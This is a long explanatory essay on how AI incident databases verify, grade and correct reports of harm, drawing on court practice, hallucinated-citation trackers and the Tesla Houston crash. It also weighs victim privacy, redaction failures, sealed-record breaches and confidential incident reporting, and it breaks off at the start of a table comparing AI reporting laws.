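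Schemes also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the list would fix that but make older totals hard to compare with new ones. If one incident number can have several schemes attached, editors can add a new scheme and keep the old labels, so researchers can still use the old categories to study long-term trends.

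## Authentic, alleged or proven: checking an entry

In 2023 lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his online database of such errors, the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations. The passenger's lawyers then handed in what looked like copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

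Anyone who checks a record of harm has to ask whether a document is authentic, whether somebody really made the allegation in it, and whether the allegation is true. The answers can differ, as they do in the Avianca case. The copies of court decisions on the docket are authentic filings, because the clerk kept what the lawyers sent, but they are fake judicial opinions. The docket also proves that the lawyers told the court the decisions were real. That claim was false, as Judge P. Kevin Castel found on 22 June 2023, when he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ruled that they had acted in bad faith.

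### How a lawsuit tests a claim

A complaint in a US civil case usually contains no sworn statements. The lawyer who signs it vouches only that she has made a reasonable inquiry and expects evidence to support the alleged facts. The defendant then has to admit or deny each allegation, and whatever he admits needs no proof. In discovery, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. If the case reaches trial, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine those witnesses before the jury decides. An appeals court checks for legal mistakes, but it rarely replaces a jury's view of the facts with its own.

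Some court orders are easily mistaken for findings. In order 119 of Coomer's case, the judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. A judge making that ruling assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would add up to a legal wrong. In order 261, the judge refused to decide the case without a trial, which means there was a real dispute for the jury to settle. An editor who read only a headline calling either order a win for Coomer could easily record the allegations as proven.

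Even a verdict can leave the facts uncertain. Jurors in most civil cases decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a juror who is 55% sure should find for the plaintiff. A verdict for the defendant may mean only that the plaintiff's evidence fell short. If a defendant never responds, the court can enter a default judgment without anyone having tested the allegations.

An entry that relies on news stories has been tested much less. A careful reporter reads the complaint, interviews witnesses and asks the company for comment, but nobody speaks under oath and the company can refuse to show its chatbot's logs. Several articles may also share one source. Many of the twenty-six articles on the Lindell brief in entry 1145 presumably relied on the same judge's order, so they don't amount to twenty-six independent checks.

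### How the three databases check entries

AIID's editors decide together whether an event counts as an incident, as Atherton, Lam and colleagues describe in *Editor's Story* (2023). At least one source must clearly support the date, the AI system, the way it caused harm and the harm itself. A company's statement is good evidence of what it said or did, but Atherton and McGregor warn that the statement may play down the company's responsibility. Editors accept a social media post by someone directly involved when there is no other direct evidence, provided they can preserve or corroborate it. They do not accept a deepfake detector's result alone as proof that AI made a video. They may use AI tools in their research but must open every source a tool cites.

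The wording of an entry depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | How an editor should word it |
|---|---|
| A news allegation or pending lawsuit | "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| The company admits the event but not wrongdoing | State the event as fact and stay cautious about cause and harm |
| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | State the finding and, where useful, who made it |
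| A settlement without an admission | Keep calling the wrongdoing alleged |
| A dispute over whether a video is AI-generated | Attribute the judgment, as in "reportedly identified as AI-generated" |

These rules are sensible, but their caution is lost when someone counts entries, because a chart of incidents per year gives an accusation the same weight as a verdict. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty, and left that to the classification schemes built on top of it. The GMF scheme, which covers technical causes, stores source passages and the annotator's reasoning beside each "known" or "potential" label, so a later editor can see why a label was uncertain and upgrade it when better evidence arrives.

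An editor may never get better evidence. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have logged what its system did, or that someone may have destroyed the logs. Establishing cause is even harder, because the editor has to judge what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave gaps.

When a case develops, AIID's editors can add a dated note to the entry. They can also record a response, which the guide defines as a concrete action such as a recall, refund, investigation or corrected filing. The guide's list of response types does not include a company's denial, but Popchanovska and colleagues included an "Avoidance & Denial" category when they used a language model to classify the responses reported in 6,893 entries from the three databases. They recorded what the press said a company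 had done or promised and did not check whether it had followed through.

AIAAIC's reviewers accept controversies as well as incidents, so some of its entries may need evidence only that a dispute took place.

At the OECD's monitor (AIM), software does most of the checking. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the monitor tracks news sources it rates as reputable. One entry, OECD's *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024), has a summary marked as AI-generated and a short explanation of why the software classed the story as it did, which a reader can compare with the article. The explanation cites real cases in which invented citations had reached legal proceedings. But the summary also covers experts' warnings about political deepfakes, so the entry describes a trend. AIID's editors would probably have filed the same article as an issue.

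Researchers have measured few error rates for automated collection or labelling. In the study of investor filings, Allmendinger and colleagues' software closely matched a person's labels on 100 incidents. That test checked whether the labels fit the descriptions of the incidents, but not whether the descriptions were true. The OECD could measure AIM's accuracy by having people read a random sample of entries and their articles. If 12 of 200 sampled entries described no harm involving AI, the error rate would be 6%, plus or minus about three percentage points. This figure would not include mistakes in the articles themselves.

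### A driver who was there after all

In April 2021 a Tesla Model S left the road near Houston, hit a tree and burned, killing two men. Rescuers found neither man in the driver's seat. A local constable told reporters that nobody had been driving, and many news stories linked the crash to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the data recovered so far showed that Autopilot had been off.

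The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in 2023 that the driver had been at the wheel and had probably moved to the back seat after the crash. It blamed the crash on excessive speed and the driver's impairment by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

The news articles were authentic, and the constable did allege that the crash was driverless, but the allegation was false. An editor who followed every rule about sources could still have recorded the crash as driverless. The constable was a police officer at the scene, a better source than most incident entries have, and he had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

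The company with the most to gain from a denial was right. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that defensive responses can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need. This criticism is often fair. The lawyers in the Avianca case, for example, defended the fake court decisions they had cited before admitting the truth. But treating a denial only as a delaying tactic assumes that it is false. It would be better for a database to record the denial as a competing claim, with any evidence the company offers.

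When later reporting undermines an entry, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause work on it or revise it to show the doubt. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, editors may reclassify or remove the entry. Removing it protects readers from a false story but also erases evidence of how often the database is wrong. If editors kept such entries in a separate list marked "overturned", anyone could calculate what share of entries based on police statements, complaints or single news stories were later overturned.

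### What a judge's ruling adds

Invented legal citations are probably the best-verified kind of AI harm, because a judge can check whether a case exists and usually records the answer in a ruling. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting these rulings in April 2025. He finds them through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

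Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that someone had relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and he calls this a judgment call.

A ruling may therefore prove that a citation is fake without proving that AI produced it. In a 2023 appeal in Western Australia, the court found that a man representing himself had cited authorities that did not exist. It said only that he may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT, so Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied". Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October. The tool was "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in 145, so about four in five did not name a program. At least one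 early entry, about a case in Manchester, may not be based on a ruling. Charlotin took it from a legal magazine and notes that it is unclear whether the court made a formal decision.

An entry doesn't always mean someone was punished, either. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 were marked as involving a professional sanction. Others recorded warnings, or orders to explain like the one Judge Wang issued before she fined Lindell's lawyers.

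Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) warns that the list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and asks readers to distinguish a judge's findings from admissions, allegations and possibilities that a court merely raised. These distinctions would work well for AI harm in general, but people who reuse the data tend to drop them. For example, an analysis published by Stanford CIS used 114 US cases from Charlotin's database and reported that 90% of the law firms were small or had a single lawyer. That percentage combines suspicion with proof, because the analysis included cases in which the other side or the court had "suspected or shown" that AI caused the errors. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, cited Charlotin's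 count of 239 US cases of hallucination by lawyers, so a judge's cautious remark can become a database entry and then part of a total in another judge's opinion.

Charlotin misses fake citations that nobody catches, those that a lawyer withdraws before the judge comments, and many from countries where court records are hard to obtain. He told Robert that his US coverage is especially strong because court information there is more accessible. He has also said that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. His data can't support that conclusion, because a count of detected errors doesn't show how many went undetected. Lee looked at a much smaller list and still called the problem significant.

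The recent fall in cases needs the same caution. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall to better AI tools, which is plausible. But the total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, and at most 117 of those were fourth-quarter decisions. At least 33 were older rulings he had only just found, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise. Better tools may also leave subtler errors that a busy judge is less likely to notice, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point.

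### Grading one disputed harm

A public record can use Lee's distinctions to grade each claim in an entry. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot told a woman to stop taking her blood thinner, and that she then had a stroke. She sues. The two claims that matter most are that the conversation is genuine and that the advice caused the stroke.

| Stage | What happens | "The conversation is genuine" | "The advice caused the stroke" |
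|---|---|---|---|
| News report | She shows a reporter screenshots | Reported | Reported |
| Complaint | Her lawyers file the whole conversation | Alleged in court | Alleged in court |
| Company response | The company confirms the conversation but says she had already stopped her pills | Admitted | Disputed |
| Judgment | The jury hears doctors from both sides and finds for her | Admitted | Found by a court |
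| Appeal | The appeals court orders a new trial because her medical expert's method was unreliable | Admitted | Disputed |

After the appeal, the claim about cause returns to "disputed", while the claim about the conversation keeps its grade. A single grade for the whole entry would hide one of these results. The word "allegedly" in the title would do the same, because the company no longer denies that its chatbot gave the advice.

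An editor also has to read the appeals court's reasons. If the judges had thrown out the verdict because the law shields chatbot companies from such claims, the jury's finding about cause would remain unrefuted. The headline would probably be "verdict overturned" in both cases. If the parties had settled before trial, the claim about cause would stay "disputed" unless new evidence came out some other way.

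Each grade should also show the date of the last check, so readers can see that wording may be outdated, like the "reportedly" in the title of entry 1145. Editors can use court alerts to learn of new developments in a case, but someone still has to read the ruling and update the entry.

### Publish early or wait for proof

A database could avoid most false entries by waiting for a court or regulator to make a finding. That would protect people and companies from accusations that later prove unfounded, and researchers could count the entries without sorting strong ones from weak ones. The database would also be easier to defend legally, since US law generally protects people who accurately summarise an official court record.

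Proof takes a long time and seldom comes. Coomer's case took more than three years to reach a verdict, and the appeal continues. A company would probably replace its chatbot's model several times before a case got that far. Lawsuits that settle, like the one against Character.AI, may never produce a finding.

Suppose 1,000 news reports describe AI harm, 950 are right, and courts eventually confirm 50. A database that waited for court confirmation would publish those 50 and leave out 900 real harms to avoid 50 false reports. These numbers are invented, and the case for publishing earlier would be weaker if half of the reports were false or if each false entry ruined somebody's reputation. But nobody knows the real share of false reports, and a database that publishes only proven cases would never collect the evidence to estimate it.

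Publishing entries early with visible grades seems the better choice for a general database, provided that the grades are part of the data. Researchers could then count only the harms that a court or regulator had found, or show them beside the allegations. Safety engineers, who may want a warning before a harm is proven, could read every entry. The proven cases would still be a skewed sample because they favour harms that people can afford to litigate, so a rise in their number might reflect more lawsuits rather than more harm.

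When a higher court reverses a decision, commercial legal databases keep the old text and attach a warning with a link to the later ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how these databases now mark authorities that AI invented. An incident database could also keep overturned entries with a correction attached, so that someone who follows an old citation doesn't reach a missing page.

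### Fingerprints and edit histories

A grade is of little use if someone can quietly change the evidence behind it. A file fingerprint, or hash, can reveal such a change. It is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

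An incident database could use fingerprints like this:

1. The editor saves the article or filing exactly as downloaded, and software computes its fingerprint.
2. The editor removes the menus and advertisements, and the software computes a second fingerprint for the cleaned text.
3. The database publishes both strings with the entry.
4. Every month an outside institution, such as a university library, stores a copy of the full list.
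5. A reader who doubts a file computes its fingerprint again and compares it with the library's copy.

Without the outside copy, somebody who broke into the database could change both an article and its fingerprint. The first fingerprint matters because cleaning can introduce mistakes. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to paraphrase or improve a source while cleaning it, and ask them to keep the original file, where possible, when the conversion has been unusually heavy. News sites also change stories after publication, so the download date should be recorded with the fingerprint.

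Courts already use this method. Since December 2017, the federal rules of evidence have let a party authenticate copied electronic data with a written certification from a qualified person, who usually compares fingerprints. When a lawyer files a document in CM/ECF, the system's notice includes a long string that helps the court check whether anyone has altered the file. RECAP's copies add some protection, because an intruder who changed a filing on the court's server could not also change every copy that users had downloaded.

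A fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone saved it. The fake decisions ChatGPT wrote in the Avianca case would pass that check, because the court still has exactly what the lawyers submitted.

Fingerprints can protect source documents, but editors have good reasons to keep changing the entry itself, so readers need a history showing who changed which field, when, on what evidence, and what the field contained before. Researchers can compare two of AIID's downloadable snapshots to find the differences, but not the reasons for them. A single change can also affect many entries. When editors merge two names for the same company, the software rewrites every entry that used the retired name, and editors cannot undo this through the ordinary interface. If they merged a parent company with its subsidiary by mistake, the parent's incident count would jump without any new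 harm. A dated log of merges would let researchers find the cause.

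## Privacy of the people named

An edit history that keeps every old version of an entry also keeps the name of a victim who asked an editor to remove it. Courts face the same conflict between keeping a full record and protecting the privacy of the people named in it. The problem was harder to notice when court files were on paper, because almost nobody went to the courthouse to read them, though anyone could.

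### Practical obscurity

In the late 1970s a CBS News correspondent wanted the FBI's rap sheets on the Medico brothers of Pennsylvania. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. The correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which helps journalists with legal disputes, sued for the files in 1979. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the file of Charles, the last survivor.

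In *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold its criminal-history file on Charles Medico from a CBS correspondent. The correspondent could have looked up arrests at local courthouses, according to MTSU's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*. But seven justices reasoned that gathering scattered records into one file threatened Medico's privacy in a way that the separate records did not, and the other two agreed with the result. The protection people get when public information about them is hard to find is called practical obscurity.

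Schulz explains in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* that the justices also took a narrow view of the public interest in such records. They asked whether a document would show what the government was doing, and one man's arrests showed very little about that. An editor of AI incident records could similarly ask whether a detail shows anything about the AI system, which a victim's name seldom does.

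The decision interprets the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand records from federal agencies. The act doesn't cover courts, so the ruling doesn't stop a court or a website from publishing a file.

Suppose a couple divorced in 1996, and the wife's sworn statement described her husband's drinking and her own treatment for depression. The paper file is later put online.

| Where the file is | What a reader needs | Who is likely to read it |
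|---|---|---|
| Courthouse basement | The county, the rough date and a free afternoon | Lawyers, or someone with a strong reason |
| Terminal in the clerk's office | A name and a trip to the courthouse | Local reporters and data collectors too |
| Court website that charges a fee | A name, an account and a few dollars | Curious neighbours and employers too |
| Free website that search engines cover | Her name, typed for any reason | Anyone who looks her up |

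The file is the same in all four rows. When it is kept in the basement, almost nobody can find it without already knowing about the divorce, but in the last row a new colleague looking for her phone number learns about her depression.

Obscurity has always protected people unevenly, though. A data company could pay someone to copy courthouse files and sell them. The federal judiciary gave this as one reason for putting its own files online, according to a report to its Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2011). Under its "public is public" policy, people should generally be able to read online whatever they could read at the courthouse. It still relies on obscurity for Social Security and certain immigration cases, where people not involved in the case have to visit the courthouse to read the filings.

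### Redaction and its failures

In 2002 Congress told the courts to protect privacy in electronic filings, and the resulting rules took effect on 1 December 2007. Rule 5.2, which covers civil cases, allows a filing to include only the last four digits of a Social Security or bank account number, a person's year of birth and a child's initials. A parallel rule for criminal cases also limits home addresses to the city and state.

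The person who files a court document has to redact it, meaning remove or black out private details, and the clerk doesn't check. This saves the courts money, but the filer is often not the person at risk. A lawyer who attaches the other side's bank records has much less reason to be careful than the account holder does.

Around 2008 Carl Malamud's organisation, Public.Resource.Org, searched PACER documents for unredacted Social Security numbers and found them in more than 1,600 cases. The judiciary analysed his data and replied that most of the filings predated the 2007 rules and that some of the rest repeated the same disclosure within a case. Its research arm, the Federal Judicial Center, then searched about 10 million documents filed over two months in 2010 and found about 2,400 with exposed numbers that no exception allowed. That is roughly one document in 4,000, but at the same rate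 about 14,400 documents a year would expose numbers.

Timothy Lee, a RECAP founder, looked for failed redactions in court filings. In *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (Freedom to Tinker, 2011), he explains that a PDF can work like a list of drawing instructions. If one instruction writes a name and the next draws a black box over it, the name is still in the file, and a reader can often copy and paste it.

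Lee wrote software to find such boxes in the 1.8 million PACER documents that RECAP held, and it found them in about 2,000. The software flagged a few hundred documents that seemed to have text under the boxes. Lee checked these by hand and confirmed 194 failures, roughly one in ten of the documents with boxes. About 130 of the 194 exposed trade secrets. Others exposed medical details, birth dates, and the names of jurors, witnesses and one child. The true number may be higher, because the software couldn't detect failures in scanned pages.

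| Search | Documents | What it looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public.Resource.Org, about 2008 | PACER filings | Social Security numbers | More than 1,600 cases |
| Federal Judicial Center, 2010 | About 10 million | Social Security numbers | About 2,400 documents |
| Timothy Lee, 2011 | 1.8 million | Boxes with readable text underneath | 194 documents |

Lee urged the courts to run software like his on every new filing before putting it online, which would be cheap and would catch many of the mistakes. In Princeton CITP's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (2011), he sorted 6,208 documents that filers had redacted and found that 4,315 contained Social Security numbers, which software can recognise. Setting aside trade secrets and addresses that the rules didn't seem to protect left about 1,000 other documents that would have exposed risky information if they hadn't been redacted.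 Many of those would be harder for software to detect because a juror's name, for example, looks like any other name.

These searches show that most filers leave out the listed identifiers, but much of what embarrasses people is not on the list. Rule 5.2 does not require a lawyer to remove testimony from Eric Coomer's therapist, for example. The committee that reviewed the rules considered whether to add mental health matters and driver's licence numbers to the list. A survey of judges, clerks and lawyers suggested that the rules were working well and needed no amendment. The survey did not include the witnesses, relatives and employees named in other people's lawsuits.

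### Sealed files and the hackers

Redaction removes a fact from a document. Sealing only limits who may read the document, so its protection depends on the security of the court's computers.

In January 2021 the judiciary announced an apparent breach of CM/ECF, its filing system (U.S. Courts, *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach*, 2021). Courts began to accept the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and to store them on computers outside that system. Most other sealed filings stayed in CM/ECF, including presentence reports, which describe a defendant's family, health and finances for the judge.

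The judiciary disclosed further attacks in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* attributes the theft to Russia, and Bloomberg also reported that the attackers used weaknesses similar to those in the earlier breach. *Wyden Calls For Independent Review of Federal Judicial Cybersecurity*, from Senator Wyden's office, criticises the courts for waiting until June 2025 to announce that users would need proof of identity besides a password. Executive agencies have had to require this since 2015.

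At least 14 courts changed their filing procedures in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases*. Some went back to paper, and KVIA, a Texas television station, described lawyers delivering filings in a plain envelope marked "SEALED DOCUMENT". Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reported that in September more than 20 courts let lawyers file sealed documents through CM/ECF again, but nobody could open them there. Bankruptcy courts were still adopting this arrangement in 2026. At the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota (2026), people allowed to read a sealed document get a paper copy from the clerk. The court's order doesn't apply to documents that are restricted but not sealed, such as the statements that contain debtors' Social Security numbers.

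The new precautions also hid documents that judges had decided to make public. Court Watch (2025), a news site that follows federal filings, found that courts had replaced sealed documents on PACER with a one-page notice that PACER charged people to open. A reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for documents that judges had since unsealed. Half put the real documents online, and the others didn't reply. None of the orders Court Watch reviewed set up regular checks on whether sealed paper documents still needed to be secret.

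State courts have had data stolen too. In October 2026, *Arizona court hack leads to theft of over 1 million American's data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that hackers had taken the personal data of 1.3 million people from Arizona's courts after someone clicked a link in an email.

An incident database with two editors is unlikely to protect confidential information better than the federal courts did. It can reduce the risk with much less effort by never collecting victims' medical records or home addresses.

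### What AI incident databases publish about victims

Many people in AI harm records never used the AI system that harmed them. Jiao and colleagues classified 316 of their 1,331 incidents involving children as sexualised depictions and another 131 as sexual exploitation, together a third of the total. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through messaging groups. The girls had no account with the app and had not consented to the images. People in the town can work out who the girls are from an entry that gives only the school and the year.

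The case for leaving out names is weaker for public figures. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has an entry on a fake video of Olena Zelenska. The entry would be useless without her name, because readers need to know which video was false.

Publicity about a suicide affects the whole family, and relatives may disagree about whether they want it. Jiao and colleagues released a version of their data with fewer personal details, yet their article gives the surname of a 14-year-old who died after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Newspapers had already published the name, so the article probably did little further harm. But the coding scheme also has a field for a source link or short summary, and a link leads readers back to the name.

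An entry about a wrongful arrest can both clear the person's name and damage it. A search result that shows only "arrested after facial recognition match" repeats the accusation, so the entry's title should begin with the mistake. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a student near Baltimore whom police handcuffed after a weapons detector misidentified a bag of chips as a gun. Readers don't need his name to learn from the detector's error.

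Under AIID's editorial guide, editors should leave out names that add nothing. But the database also stores the full text of each article, and to protect accuracy, editors may not rewrite a source while cleaning it. A name left out of the summary can therefore still appear in the attached reports, where a text search will find it. AIID could fix this by showing the full text of articles that name private victims only to logged-in researchers, and showing everyone else the headline and publisher.

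At the OECD's monitor (AIM), software writes the summaries, so an editor may never consider whether a victim's name belongs in one. AIAAIC's reviewers could catch such a name, but anyone can copy its spreadsheet in a few seconds, including any name the reviewers missed.

### Broad categories in place of stories

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that standard incident reports use broad categories instead of narrative text. The article draws on 23 experts, including AIID's McGregor and Paeth. It deals with attacks on AI agents, where the secrets often belong to companies, but the method could protect victims too. It also suggests adjusting the detail to the purpose, so that the public, people trying to reproduce the failure and a court would each see a different amount.

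Each category has to contain enough reports that nobody stands out. In Jiao and colleagues' data, the largest category of harm to individual children has 475 incidents, but "reputational" has one and "human rights and civil liberties" has two. Anyone who knows the story behind the single reputational case could recognise it. Combining fields makes cases easier to recognise. With 11 categories of harm, 13 years and four families of failure, there are 572 possible combinations for the 1,219 incidents that have a harm category, an average of about two incidents each.

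One remedy is to merge or hide the small groups. Another, called differential privacy, adds a random number to each published count so that readers can't tell whether any one person is in it. In a common version, where each person adds at most one to the count, the typical size of the random number (its standard deviation) is √2/ε. The people who run the database choose ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, the typical error is about 2.8, which hardly matters for a count of 475 but is larger than a count of two. Counts of the rarest harms would become unreliable first, and those may be the harms that engineers have never heard of.

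Categories also leave out the explanation. Jiao and colleagues label the Character.AI case "loss of life" and "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". The second label means that the product seemed too human. In their narrative, they add that the relationship lasted months and that the chatbot had no way to direct a user in crisis to help. They conclude that each message could pass a safety test while the whole conversation ended in harm. A developer who read only the labels would probably not learn to test whole conversations.

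Without the narrative, nobody can check the labels either. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team labelled the incidents separately. In a sample of 150, their agreement before they settled their differences was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional. If they had published only labels, readers could not have checked the ones they doubted.

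### One entry at three levels

A database could keep an account of the harm but limit who can read it. For example, a record might describe a boy who used an app to make a fake nude image of a 15-year-old classmate, which then spread through their school.

| | Public | Vetted researcher | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person harmed | A girl under 18 who did not use the app | Aged 15; changed schools afterwards | Contact details for her parents' lawyer |
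| Place | Country | State and size of town | Name of the school |
| Date | 2026 | March 2026 | Exact date |
| System | Name of the app | Version, and whether it checked ages | – |
| What happened | A classmate made a fake nude from an ordinary photo and shared it | How it spread, and how long the school and the app's maker took to respond | Her own statement, if she agrees |
| Evidence | "Two news articles and a police statement" | Links to all three | – |

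Parents and lawmakers can still learn from the public version which app made the image. Researchers can see enough to work out what might have stopped it from spreading. No access level should include the image itself, because US law can treat an altered sexual image of an identifiable child as child abuse material and its possession as a crime.

The main loss, in the last row, is that public readers would have to trust the editor's description of the evidence, while elsewhere in the database they could open the articles and judge for themselves. That loss is justified to protect a child or a victim of sexual abuse, but not to protect a lawyer who filed a bad brief, so the editor should apply the three levels only where an entry exposes a private victim.

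Someone also has to vet the researchers. A university could do this for the database and require them to promise not to identify or contact anyone in the records. Approved researchers should be able to share the detailed version with each other so that they can check each other's counts, which is difficult under PACER's fee exemption.

The sealed level should contain very little. It holds the lawyer's contact details so that an editor can ask the family a question or tell them about a correction. Editors could keep these details on an offline computer and set a date for deleting them. Court Watch's findings are a good reason to set that date at the start. Otherwise, sealed records tend to stay sealed because nobody looks at them again.

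### Removal and the copies that remain

People who find their own case through Google can ask Free Law Project to block the page from search engines, while the document stays available on CourtListener. The project generally removes a document only if a court orders it to. In the divorce example, blocking the page would move the file from the last row of the table back to about the third. The public record would stay intact, but most people would no longer come across the file by accident.

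The AI Incident Database has a contact page and a public list of flagged incidents, but its *About* page gives no procedure for a victim who wants a name removed. It could adopt the search-engine rule at once, since blocking a page from search engines takes little work and destroys no evidence. Its editors are also freer than a court archive to delete a name, because they write the entries themselves. A company that wants its name removed has a much weaker claim and should have to show that the entry is wrong.

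Neither step changes copies that other people have already made. Anyone can download the complete AIID database, and researchers have merged it with AIM and AIAAIC in several new collections. A name that an editor deletes today can remain in all of these copies. Anyone who compares an old download with a new one can also see which names are missing, so a deletion may draw attention to the person it was meant to protect.

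A database can limit the damage in several steps:

1. The editor removes the name from the live entry, the attached articles and the downloadable files.
2. The edit history records that a person asked for a removal, without keeping the old text.
3. The database waits for its next regular release, so that the removal appears among many routine changes.
4. It sends known users of the data a list of incident numbers to refresh, with no names or reasons.
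5. Under the download terms, users have to apply those updates.

The third step delays protection for the downloadable files, so urgent cases, such as one involving a stalking victim's address, should skip it. The fifth step works only on people who obey the terms. File fingerprints are less of a worry because nobody can rebuild an article from its fingerprint. However, someone who already has the same file could confirm that the database once held it.

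Malamud redacted some of his court documents before giving them to RECAP's archive, so the free copies exposed less personal information than the originals on PACER. AI incident editors can also redact records before publishing them, which is much more effective than redacting them after people have downloaded copies.

### Named or anonymous

US courts normally require people to sue under their own names, mainly so that the public can see who is using the courts. Judges sometimes allow a pseudonym such as "Jane Doe", especially in cases about sexual abuse. The reason for requiring real names hardly applies to a victim in an incident database, who hasn't asked a public body for anything.

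Anonymity can still work against victims. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He told his story publicly and sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would not arrest people based on such a match alone. His case would have been easier to ignore if he had been known only as "a Detroit man". The mother of the boy in the Character.AI case also sued in her own name and has spoken publicly about his death. An editor who deleted these names to protect the families would be overriding their decision to speak publicly.

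Names also help editors, because they usually show whether two articles about a death in the same city describe the same person. Editors can compare the names privately without publishing them.

The best default is to leave out the names of private victims and add one when the person asks, because an editor can add a missing name the next day but can't recall copies of a published one. Before adding a name, the editor should explain to the victim that publishing it can't be undone, since someone who wants publicity during a lawsuit may feel differently ten years later. Children should be able to decide again as adults, even if a parent has already agreed.

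Deciding whether to name someone is harder when the person has died. If close relatives disagree, an editor has no good way to choose between them and should probably leave the name out. This gives only partial protection, because the articles that already name the person will still exist. But people usually stop reading old news stories, whereas a database is built to keep them easy to find.

Asking each victim takes time, and it would be impossible for the thousands of entries AIM generates automatically. Software could instead remove the names of private people from summaries by default, with a person checking a sample for mistakes. AIID could start with entries about children, sexual images and suicides, where a mistake would do the most harm.

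Victims who want to take part could also write a short account for the entry. Jiao and colleagues found that a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or an online platform had told the story in all 1,331 of their incidents, and none included the child's own account.

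## Reports that companies and governments keep confidential

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI harm that victims and reporters lack, such as a system's logs, its users' complaints and the engineers' account of what went wrong. Several governments now require some companies to report serious incidents, but the officials who receive these reports mostly have no duty to publish them. US court files, by contrast, are open unless a judge finds a good reason to close them.

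### A company that sued in secret

Anyone who asks a federal judge to seal a document must show that a specific interest outweighs the public's right to read it. The judge should give the public notice and a chance to object, consider milder steps such as redaction, and explain the decision. In 2011 a manufacturer in a dispute over a government database of harm asked a judge to keep the entire lawsuit secret.

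The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission runs SaferProducts.gov, a public database of reports from consumers, doctors and officials about dangerous products. The agency forwards each report to the manufacturer, which may comment or object that the report is inaccurate. The agency normally publishes the report ten business days after forwarding it.

When the manufacturer learned that the agency planned to publish a report linking its product to a baby's death, it sued in Maryland to stop publication. It asked the judge to seal the case and let it sue as "Company Doe". The case stayed sealed for about nine months while the judge considered that request. In 2012 he ruled that the report was misleading and barred the agency from publishing it. He also kept most of the file secret, reasoning that an open lawsuit would do the damage the company had sued to prevent.

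The agency dropped its appeal, so the report stayed out of the database. Public Citizen and two other consumer groups appealed against the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, ordered the judge to open the whole file. The court gave four main reasons:

- The First Amendment gives the public a right to read a court's opinion and the evidence behind a ruling that decides a case.
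- That right extends to the docket, since people cannot object to secrecy in a case they don't know exists.
- A company's fear for its reputation does not justify sealing, though a trade secret might.
- The public has a strong interest in lawsuits against government agencies, because they show how the agencies do their work.

The company won its case but did not get the privacy it had sued for. In those five states, a firm that believes a report is false has to either accept a public entry or challenge it in a public lawsuit, which probably discourages some justified objections. But the open file is more useful to parents than the report alone would have been, because it includes the accusation, the company's objections and the judge's reasons for calling the report misleading.

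### What the AI reporting laws require

Unlike with open court records, under the main AI reporting rules in Europe and the United States the public has to justify seeing a report, and usually has nobody to ask.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US bill H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
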